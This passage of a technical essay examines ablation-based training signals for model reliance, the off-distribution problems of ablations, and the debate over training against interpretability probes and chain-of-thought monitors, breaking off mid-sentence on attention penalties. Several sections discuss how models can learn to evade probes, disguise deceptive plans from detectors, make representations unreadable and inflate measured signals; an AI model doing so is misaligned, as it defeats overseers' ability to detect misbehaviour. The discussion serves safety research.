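Pruning the same model gives similar evidence. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed components of GPT-2-small one at a time, keeping each removal that barely changed the output on a single task. When the task was completing three-letter acronyms, accuracy under zero ablation collapsed once they had cut the model's size by more than about 20%. When they replaced each component with its mean instead, they could discard all but two of the 144 attention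 heads, and the resulting model was 33% smaller and answered every validation prompt correctly. Nearly all the heads therefore contributed little more than a constant on this task. The paper suggests that zeroing a head removes this constant and pushes later components off-distribution.

Neither experiment involved a model in training. Both ablated internal components, whereas most of the training methods hide part of an image or text. CFPO is the closest match because it substitutes an average inside the attention layers.

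### How an intervention leaves the natural region

The trouble with resample ablation has a geometric explanation. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat a model's activations on ordinary inputs as a region in space, with one axis for each number in an activation. They ask whether an intervention can move an activation outside that region. They analyse coordinate patching, which replaces some of an activation's numbers with those from the activation on another input and keeps the rest.

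In their simplest case, the region is a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Two natural activations lie on its edge, at (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

Patching can leave almost any region of natural activations. It always stays inside only if the region contains every combination of individually possible values. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural activation with the right first coordinate, copying in the second coordinate from an activation that has it, then the third, and so on. If patching never leaves the region, each step stays inside, so the combination must be inside too. Among regions without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. A trained network's activations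 don't fill such a box, because its components share a great deal of information and therefore limit one another's values.

The theorem guarantees that some patches leave the region but doesn't establish what fraction do. If natural activations filled the disc evenly, and a researcher combined coordinates from two randomly drawn examples, only about 9% of the results would fall outside. The fraction in a real model has to be measured.

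Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from natural ones in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search, swaps a learned part of the activation between two inputs. The measure was the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points of one set must travel to match another. For all three interventions, the distance between altered and natural activations was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. The experiment did not include zero, mean or optimal ablation, and Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone doesn't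 make a method invalid.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a change v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the output can't change. Similarly, suppose a component naturally takes only the values −10 and +10, and later layers depend only on its sign. Setting it to +3 then has the same effect as setting it to +10.

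Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it sets off computations that natural inputs leave inactive. One of their examples amounts to a resample ablation. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y decides the answer. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. When all four values are 1, y is 1. If a researcher replaces h₂ with 3, its value on another input, y becomes −1 and the answer flips. The researcher would record a large ablation effect for h₂, although h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing to the answer in the full state. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. In another of their examples, an intervention changes a classifier's decision by switching on a unit that stays silent on every natural input.

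The damage can also depend on context. In an extended version of that classifier, the altered activation doesn't change the answer when a separate contextual value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the answer switches to a third class, which normally requires a contextual value of at least 1. Testing an intervention on one set of prompts therefore doesn't establish that it is safe on others. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where the model's own responses form much of the context and change during training.

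Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. Saying that an ablation effect shows the model relies on what was ablated is a claim about how the model computes its answer when nothing is ablated. An effect that runs through a normally silent pathway is no evidence for that claim. Grant and colleagues suggest that researchers report how far their interventions diverge from natural states and test them in several contexts. They also offer a loss that pulls interventions back towards natural states.

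### Masked images and the retraining test

Hiding part of an image also puts a model in an unfamiliar state. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that covering a small part of a picture, wherever it was, could make convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, name the wrong object. The networks appeared to classify the pattern of the mask rather than what was still visible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces an example of a network labeling a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when squares of the picture are masked, which makes it somewhat resemble one.

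According to the textbook, painting pixels a fixed colour adds information as well as removing it, because the arrangement of the painted pixels is visible. Removing pixels at random can disturb a classifier more than removing them in an orderly way. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that the bias also undermined LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by hiding regions of the image and recording what changes. LIME's explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

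A small vision transformer did much better on the flatworm image, either keeping its original prediction or choosing a reasonable label for what was still visible. The models trained with PAPO and VPPO also process images with transformers, so they may be less prone to this bias than convolutional networks. But that evidence comes from naming objects, and a transformer that can still recognise a flatworm might misread a diagram with half its labels blacked out.

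When a network's accuracy falls on masked images, the cause may be missing information or the images' unfamiliarity, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the two are hard to tell apart. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test that separates them, called ROAR (remove and retrain). A researcher ranks the pixels of every image by their estimated importance, removes the top fraction from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on masked images, they are no longer off-distribution. If its accuracy is still much lower than when the same number of random pixels is removed, the removed pixels held information that the rest did not. If accuracy stays high, either the removed pixels were unimportant or other pixels carry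 the same information.

The difference can be large. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Pixels were removed starting with those ranked most important. For three of the ranking methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, so the remaining 30% still contained enough information to classify the images as well as before.

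*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in distribution, but points out that every measurement requires a full training run. That rules it out for any method that needs an ablation effect at each training step. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the test evaluates the retrained network instead of the original. Retraining shows what a network could learn from the remaining pixels, but developers who train for reliance want to know what their current model is using.

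The new network in ROAR learns to answer as well as it can from what remains of the input. PAPO also exposes the model to masked images during training, but its extra term pushes the output on the masked image away from the output on the full one, so there is no reason to expect the model to learn a sensible response to missing patches.

### Findings that survive a change of ablation

If spoofing dominated every measurement, switching to another replacement value should overturn most findings. Several groups have tried this, with mixed results.

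The advice to prefer mean ablation to zero ablation has exceptions. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting the units to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their means, probably because these units output zero whenever their input is negative, which makes zero a common value and the mean a rare one. The result is a counterexample to a blanket rule against zero ablation, but it supports the objection's underlying idea that unfamiliar values cause the damage.

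In many recent language models, the choice between zero and mean ablation may hardly matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical rule, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to a mean. Across rules, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations are very close to zero in the first five models, while GPT-2's often differ considerably from zero. Li and Janson's figures come from GPT-2-small, so the gap they found between zero and mean ablation may be unusually wide.

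The paper describes its mean as an average over all units in all layers. If that was a single pooled number, positive and negative units would largely cancel, and mean ablation would almost automatically give results close to those of zero ablation. Two ablations can also agree and both be wrong, since they may spoof in the same way. Mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so roughly three quarters of the measured effect appeared even with units that had no particular connection to the rule.

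Comparisons between large effects have held up well. Several concern circuits, small sets of components that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For circuits made of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. With one of their two ways of finding circuits, average necessity, which excludes the loss from ablating a random set, was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86.

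*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero and mean ablation can both push activations off-distribution, so it repeats its main comparison with each method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one result, mean-ablating the neurons for one domain of tasks lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in that domain and by 0.6 in the others. If off-distribution activations had disrupted the model generally, accuracy in the other domains would have fallen further.

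Results are more fragile when a researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit with a group of heads that had scored close to zero for importance, and checked the results by switching from mean to zero ablation. Removing the circuit still did far more damage than removing the low-scoring heads (34.6 versus 3.8 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 16.0 versus 5.6 on a three-billion-parameter one). But when the larger model kept only one group, the low-scoring heads preserved its behaviour better than the circuit did (69.9 versus 64.0). The paper suggests that redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the task, may explain such scores.

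*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, under resample ablation, circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model, but it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The zero-ablation test was extreme, though. It zeroed 71% to 95% of the connections between components, and accuracy fell below 0.4% in models with 410 million parameters or more. PAPO and VPPO remove part of the input instead of keeping only a small circuit, which puts them closer to the robust cases, although hiding 60% of an image is a large removal.

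Rankings can also depend on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2-small to find backup heads, which cause self-repair by taking over when other heads fail. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. The replacement mattered much less for the paper's own ranking, which measures a head's effect while other heads are also ablated, the condition in which backup heads take over. That ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement tested.

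Two ablation methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of x's so far. The model uses the information in one connection only to work out each token's position, and that information is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys the information and breaks the model, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all of them found the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them by the matching ablation.

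The choice between these questions is fairly clear for a training signal, because reliance concerns information about the current example, so harm from losing a constant shouldn't count towards it. *Thinking Sparks!* rightly treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that the model needs a head under complete removal.

### A drop of more than 200 nats

When Khandoga and colleagues replaced spans of reasoning with padding tokens, the log-probability of the final answer fell by an average of 221 nats for spans in correct solutions and 235 nats for spans in incorrect ones.

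These numbers are far too large to represent missing information about a short answer. Suppose that masking a span removed all information about the answer, leaving the model to assign equal probability to a million candidates. Even if the answer's probability had been 1 beforehand, its log-probability would fall by only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A fall of 221 nats divides the probability by about 10⁹⁶. Either the model must assign high probability to something else, or the score must cover more than a short answer.

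The published formula allows for the second possibility. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the "final answer span" without dividing by their number, so a long span could produce a large total. Khandoga and colleagues don't state how long the spans were. A model that guessed among a million equally likely tokens at every position would need 16 tokens to lose 221 nats. In a problem whose answer is 28, a number one or two tokens long, masking one calculation lowered the total log-probability by 806 nats. At that rate, a loss of 806 nats would take 59 tokens.

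Another of their scores is hard to explain even with a long span. Masking the heading of one step raised the answer's log-probability by 633 nats. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the answer's log-probability in the full state must have been −633 or lower. But the model had just generated that answer under settings that favour probable tokens. Text generated this way usually loses well under 1 nat of log-probability per token, so the span would have to be many hundreds of tokens long. Either the span contained much more than the answer, or the computation differed from the published formula. Until we know which, we can't tell how much of the 221 nats is spoofing.

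Padding is nonetheless a likely source of spoofing. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that the model never saw padding tokens in the middle of a text during pretraining, and that its behaviour may reflect more than the absence of the information. They also found that masking longer spans had larger effects, with a correlation of 0.56. They attribute this to longer spans containing more reasoning, but masking a longer span also inserts more padding.

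Because the method rescales the scores, only their relative sizes within a solution matter. In the problem with the answer 28, Oliver has to avoid mango at a buffet with 36 dishes. The two highest of the nine scores, 806 and 646, belong to calculations of how many dishes contain mango. The third highest, 387, belongs to "Break down the problem step by step", a phrase with no information about the buffet. The lowest, 102, belongs to the final calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28. Khandoga and colleagues say this score is low because the subtraction is mechanical once the model has counted the mango dishes, but that doesn't explain why the opening phrase scores so high.

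Applying their formula to these scores gives the opening phrase a weight of 1.9 and the final calculation a weight of 0.5, so the filler gets nearly four times as much weight as the calculation that produces the answer. Across many problems, however, the scores do carry some useful information, since reversing the weights lowered accuracy.

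## The objection that a measure stops measuring once it is trained on

Even if an ablation were free of spoofing and its effect closely tracked reliance when training began, the effect could become a misleading measure as training continued. Training on the effect would favour anything that increased it, and greater reliance is only one way to do that. This second objection comes from an older debate about detectors of deception and other unwanted thoughts.

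### Why some researchers keep measurements out of training

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. One of its standard tools is the probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether something, such as an intention to deceive, is present. Adding the probe's score to the loss looks like a simple way to train deception out of a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. A model can lower the detector's score by abandoning a deceptive plan or by representing the same plan in a form the detector misses, and the loss rewards both. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought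 optimizes against interpretability."

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turns the argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the techniques they use to analyse that method. Developers rely on those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and a model trained against them learns to defeat them.

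On this view, measurements of a model's internals are most useful as a test kept out of training. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, defends the distinction between validating and training with an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Suppose only 10% of training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 recipes, 9 produce aligned models that pass and 9 produce misaligned models that pass. A developer who discards every model that fails therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Now suppose the developer trains on the test, and a small change to the parameters lets a misaligned model pass without becoming aligned. Every model then passes,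 and the chance of ending up with an aligned one falls back to 10%.

The result assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, which the two sides dispute. The test must also be good at telling aligned models from the rest. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, so filtering raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

High accuracy doesn't make a measure safe to train on. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. After 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a probe separated the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

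### Every training signal is a proxy

The best-known reply is *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the behaviour developers want. Human approval of an answer is one such proxy, and a model can learn to produce answers that merely look good. Developers conventionally accept training on behaviour and frown on training on written reasoning, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals. Experiments are needed to find out which proxies remain good measures once they are trained on.

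Nanda adds that some goals, such as doing something for the right reasons, may be easiest to specify using a model's internals. Developers who train on ablation effects do so for much the same reason. Nanda also doubts that the test set its defenders want to protect is very useful yet, and in February 2026 did not trust any existing lie detector.

Bronson Schoen objected in a comment on Nanda's post that the analogy with behaviour overlooks the purpose of a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and then the internals, but once they train on the internals they have nothing left to check. If the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved, or its internals may have become harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden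 of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, and that a nonlinear probe, or a probe for another concept, may still work after training breaks a linear one.

Later work mostly accepts training on some proxies and focuses on which ones to hold back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, published in April, recommends training on several different proxies and evaluating with others that fail in different ways. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that some proxies are more useful for training while others are more useful if held back.

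In July, the interpretability company Goodfire announced a training platform and used it to reproduce a method that uses probes as rewards. Critics on social media accused Goodfire of implementing the forbidden technique. Rauno Arike (2026) replied in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* that developers may train on any proxy if they keep some uncorrelated measures for validation. Two measures can be correlated because training on one degrades the other, or because they miss the same misbehaviour. Experiments with monitors have produced both evasion and honest behaviour. Yudelson (2026) found in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* that a monitor can degrade even when it is left out of training.

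### Frozen and retrained tools

Nanda worries more about training against a probe that is regularly retrained than against a frozen one. If developers train against a frozen probe, the model may learn to evade it, but they can probably train a new probe on the finished model. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps or so, the model has to evade each new version. That may make the training more effective, but Nanda expects it to produce models whose representations no probe can easily read.

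One commenter found this inconsistent, arguing that a model that has evaded one linear probe by moving a concept to a new direction may keep moving it, and that each new probe would find it again. Nanda answered that repeatedly retraining the probe puts much more pressure on the model to make the concept unreadable to probes in general. Neither offered an experiment that settles the point.

An ablation effect is closer to the retrained probe, because every measurement comes from the current model and only the stored averages in mean ablation can go out of date. Moving information about a picture to different components doesn't evade a mask over the picture, because the mask removes the information before it reaches any component. But developers can't get a new measure after training, as they could by fitting a new probe, because applying the same mask to the finished model gives them the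 number that training was designed to raise.

### Giving the model an easier alternative

Nanda's other main reply is that a signal doesn't always have to be robust to everything training might do. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, tends to make whichever changes are easiest. If the model can do well at its task only by defeating the developers' intervention, the intervention must withstand every way training might find to defeat it. But if the model can also do well in a way the developers accept, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than switching to that solution.

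Nanda's example is concept ablation fine-tuning. This method ablates an unwanted concept inside the model while training continues on the ordinary task. Interpretability researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and removing it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, the result is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

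If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The ablation sets the first number, which carried the concept, to zero and leaves the second unchanged. While the ablation is in place, the model can't lower its loss by using whatever that direction carried, so training favours solutions that don't depend on it.

The method rewards only task performance and doesn't measure an ablation effect, whereas a masked-state penalty gives the model a score to increase. The model can still get around the ablation by representing the concept along another direction, but training favors this only if the task is hard to learn otherwise. Nanda, who worked on the method, says only that it seems to "somewhat work", which is modest support for the argument.

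Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes "not fighting gradient descent" the principle of a research programme. The company wants to see what a model would learn from each example and then choose which parts it learns. To illustrate this, Goodfire uses a text that solves maths problems in pirate speech. It multiplies the gradient from this text by the directions of labelled features, weights each result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. This produces a list of what the update would strengthen, including mathematics, pirate speech and encouraging language.

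Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient and keeping the rest fails, because the model finds another way to express what it learns from the data. The text is all in pirate speech, so a model can't predict it well without learning to talk like a pirate. Goodfire says that other algorithms can make the selection, but the essay doesn't describe them. It lists concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among the methods that inspired the programme. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second method, which masks gradients to confine a capability to a chosen part of a network.

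Goodfire also proposes separate tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slow, compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Goodfire concedes that the plan is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together.

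Goodfire's main evidence so far is an experiment on false factual claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards from probes that assessed whether it had properly corrected or withdrawn such claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. False claims fell by 58%, and the probes worked equally well on the trained model afterwards.

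Most of the reduction came from the system around the model, which corrected errors as they appeared. This prevented later errors that would have built on them, accounting for 35 of the 58 percentage points, and the corrections themselves account for about 12.5. The trained model also made fewer false claims on its own, which contributed 10. The result still fits Nanda's argument because, as Arike notes, a model can easily state what it knows and otherwise admit that it doesn't know, so it has an honest way to earn the reward.

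Developers could measure ablation effects on a frozen copy too. The copy would process the trained model's response with and without the image, and a large difference would mean that the response contains information from the image. The trained model could not inflate this difference by changing how it reacts to masked images. But the test would measure only what is in the text, and the model may describe an image in detail without that description influencing its answer. Reliance on the image is a property of the model being trained, so a frozen copy can provide only indirect evidence of it.

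### Loops that leave the measured part alone

Byrnes accepts the objection for the straightforward training of language models against interpretability tools, but proposes an exception modelled on the human brain. People can feel compassion for a distant friend just because they believe the friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read beliefs. Yet people don't generally escape the feeling by ceasing to believe in the suffering. Byrnes explains this by arguing that the brain learns beliefs and desires separately, using prediction errors to update beliefs and rewards to update desires. The reward depends on beliefs but doesn't directly change them, so it creates no direct pressure to make them unreadable.

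About a week after publishing, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, and a probe detects only one of them. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system more likely to try it again. Commenters suggested using gradient routing to confine reward updates to the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or could be given them without losing performance.

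Arike draws a related distinction for reinforcement learning, citing a proof from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. In the usual algorithms, each response contributes an update of the form

A · ∇ ln p(response)

where A is the advantage and ∇ ln p(response) is the direction that makes the response more probable. A probe's score can change A, but the algorithm never differentiates the score itself. The model therefore gets no direct instruction to write the same response with different activations. The indirect pressure is that responses which happen to fool the probe become more common. One commenter on Nanda's post considers this worse, guessing that evasion learned through rewards would work against many probes, while direct gradients would defeat only the probe in use.

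Among ablation methods, PAPO and CFPO train directly on the measured difference between the masked and unmasked passes, which can increase that difference without changing what the model writes. Blocking the gradient through the masked pass would not fully separate the two passes, because both use the same parameters.

VPPO and counterfactual importance weighting apply only indirect pressure, so Byrnes's correction holds for them. They won't directly create a misleading ablation effect, but they may reinforce one that arises by chance. This is a reason to prefer weighting over maximising, in addition to weighting's slightly better accuracy in controlled comparisons.

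### How far the argument applies to ablation

Mowshowitz's rule would forbid training on ablation effects, since ablation is a technique for analysing how a model reaches its output. But the reasoning behind the rule concerns detectors, such as probes that classify a model's thoughts, because a model can keep a thought while disguising it. An ablation effect is a change in the output, which is real however the model represents its thoughts. Training can still make that change poor evidence that the model relies on the ablated part when it has the full state.

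That inference may be easier to break than a good probe. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to…*, a short post on the same dispute, argues that the danger depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant features without damaging its own thinking. A model that hides a plan from a probe must still be able to use the plan, but learning to respond differently to a half-blackened picture would barely affect its usefulness, because users rarely send such pictures. The change may slightly affect its ordinary behaviour because the parameters are shared, but the task reward doesn't otherwise discourage it.

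Nanda's argument about easy alternatives is only partly reassuring. In a counting problem, looking at the picture raises both the task reward and the ablation effect, so both favor the honest solution. But when the text of a question already contains the answer, the two goals conflict, because the simplest correct solution uses the text and produces almost no ablation effect. The form of the signal also matters. Goodfire's probes provide little further incentive once a model has stopped making false claims. A KL divergence has no upper limit, so a masked-state penalty continues to encourage a larger effect even after the model relies on the image completely.

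The argument about held-out tests applies most directly, because a developer who trains on masked images can no longer treat a large masking effect as independent evidence that the model uses the images. Testing with a different mask would help little, since a model that has learned to fail on damaged images would probably pass that test too. This is Arike's second kind of correlation, a shared blind spot. A better test replaces the image with an undamaged one that has a different correct answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Developers could also leave ablation out of training and, as MacDermott suggests, use it to choose among models trained in other ways.

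Ablation tests are harder to replace for written reasoning. Developers read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing, and removing a step to see whether the answer changes is one of the few direct checks that the reasoning affects the answer. If developers train on that effect, they need another check, and a program can't score the influence of a reasoning step as easily as it can score an answer about a new picture.

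## Whether attention shows what a model relies on

Attention weights are an obvious candidate for a second measure of reliance because a transformer computes them in every forward pass, giving each word or image patch a number without any masking. Some developers use them to check a model, and others now train on them directly. Both uses assume that a model relies most on the positions with the most weight.

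### Why weight and influence can differ

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by that position's weight and adds up the results. For three words, this is

output = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃

where each h is a vector and the weights α add up to one. Suppose that a network classifies film reviews and receives "Truly dull film". In this invented example each vector is a single number, and negative numbers count towards a negative verdict.

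| Word | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| film | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

"Film" gets twice the weight of "dull" but contributes one twentieth as much, because its vector is so small.

The vectors also rarely represent single words, because earlier layers have usually mixed information between positions. The vector at "film" may already contain information about "dull". If this changes the value at "film" to −3, the output is −3.0. Removing the weight on "dull" and rescaling the other two to add up to one still gives an output of about −2.6. The verdict depends on the word "dull", even though the largest weight is on "film" and removing the weight on "dull" changes little.

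### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights produce different predictions. They expected both to hold if attention explained predictions. They trained networks to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer on top. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so its vector at each word can carry information from the whole text.

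Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the change in the prediction after deleting the word, which is an ablation effect. The weights' ranking of words agreed only weakly with the rankings from the other two measures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion, depending on the dataset and class. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, which suggests that mixing information across words causes much of the disagreement.

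Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking by importance is arbitrary, and this can lower the correlation between attention and gradients or deletion. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but point out that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Noise from irrelevant words should have affected all three comparisons.

For the second test, they kept a trained network fixed and replaced only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often left the prediction almost unchanged, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative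 weights emphasised "was", but the network gave a score of 0.01 with both. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving weight away from those words changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They trained classifiers on product, film and business reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers, then set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. This usually changed the output more than removing a randomly chosen weight. But in the networks that applied attention to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted category for 84.2% to 89.6% of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each reveal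 the category, so the network can classify the document without any one of them.

They then removed items one after another until the predicted category changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network that mixed information between positions, gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as attention ranking needed fewer than gradient ranking, counted by document. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

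Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. The search chose new weights separately for every text and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so no trained network had produced those weights. They also argued that attention provides "an" explanation rather than "the" explanation, and that finding another does not make it false.

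They proposed four tests. In the simplest, they retrained a network with all positions weighted equally. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed and altering it could not reveal much, and they dropped those datasets. They next trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the weights vary without manipulation. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between these networks, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records less surprising.

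The third test used the LSTM's weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. IMDb and SST are collections of film reviews.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
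| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | Copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | Copied from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights mark informative words. This does not establish that the LSTM used those words for its own predictions.

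The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to copy the original's predictions with different attention. Its loss was

L = difference in predictions − λ · D(new weights, original weights)

where D is the KL divergence. Like a masked-state penalty, this loss rewards a divergence, here between two sets of attention weights. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.905, slightly above the original, while its weights were on average 0.615 from the original's on a scale that ends at 0.693. A trained network can therefore predict equally well with very different weights. These weights were poor guides for the simpler network on three of the four datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter. They nonetheless advise caution to anyone who wants the one true account of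 how a network reached its prediction. Developers who train for reliance need something close to that.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find which inputs a model relies on. Gradients and deletion account for the whole computation from input to prediction, while an attention weight describes only one step, where each vector may already combine information from several words. Computing a gradient takes only one additional backward pass. They also warn that deleting a word can produce an input unlike the training data. The ablations that critics used to test attention are therefore imperfect too, and a disagreement between attention and ablation does not by itself show which is wrong.

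Most of this debate concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that making the attention weights equal hardly affected text classification, and argued that conclusions from such tasks might not apply to others. Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights substantially harm translation. Transformers differ even more from those classifiers, because they have many attention heads in every layer and mix information repeatedly.

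### What happens when attention is penalised

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained on attention weights directly. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty for attending to them:

L = L_task − λ · ln(1 − s)

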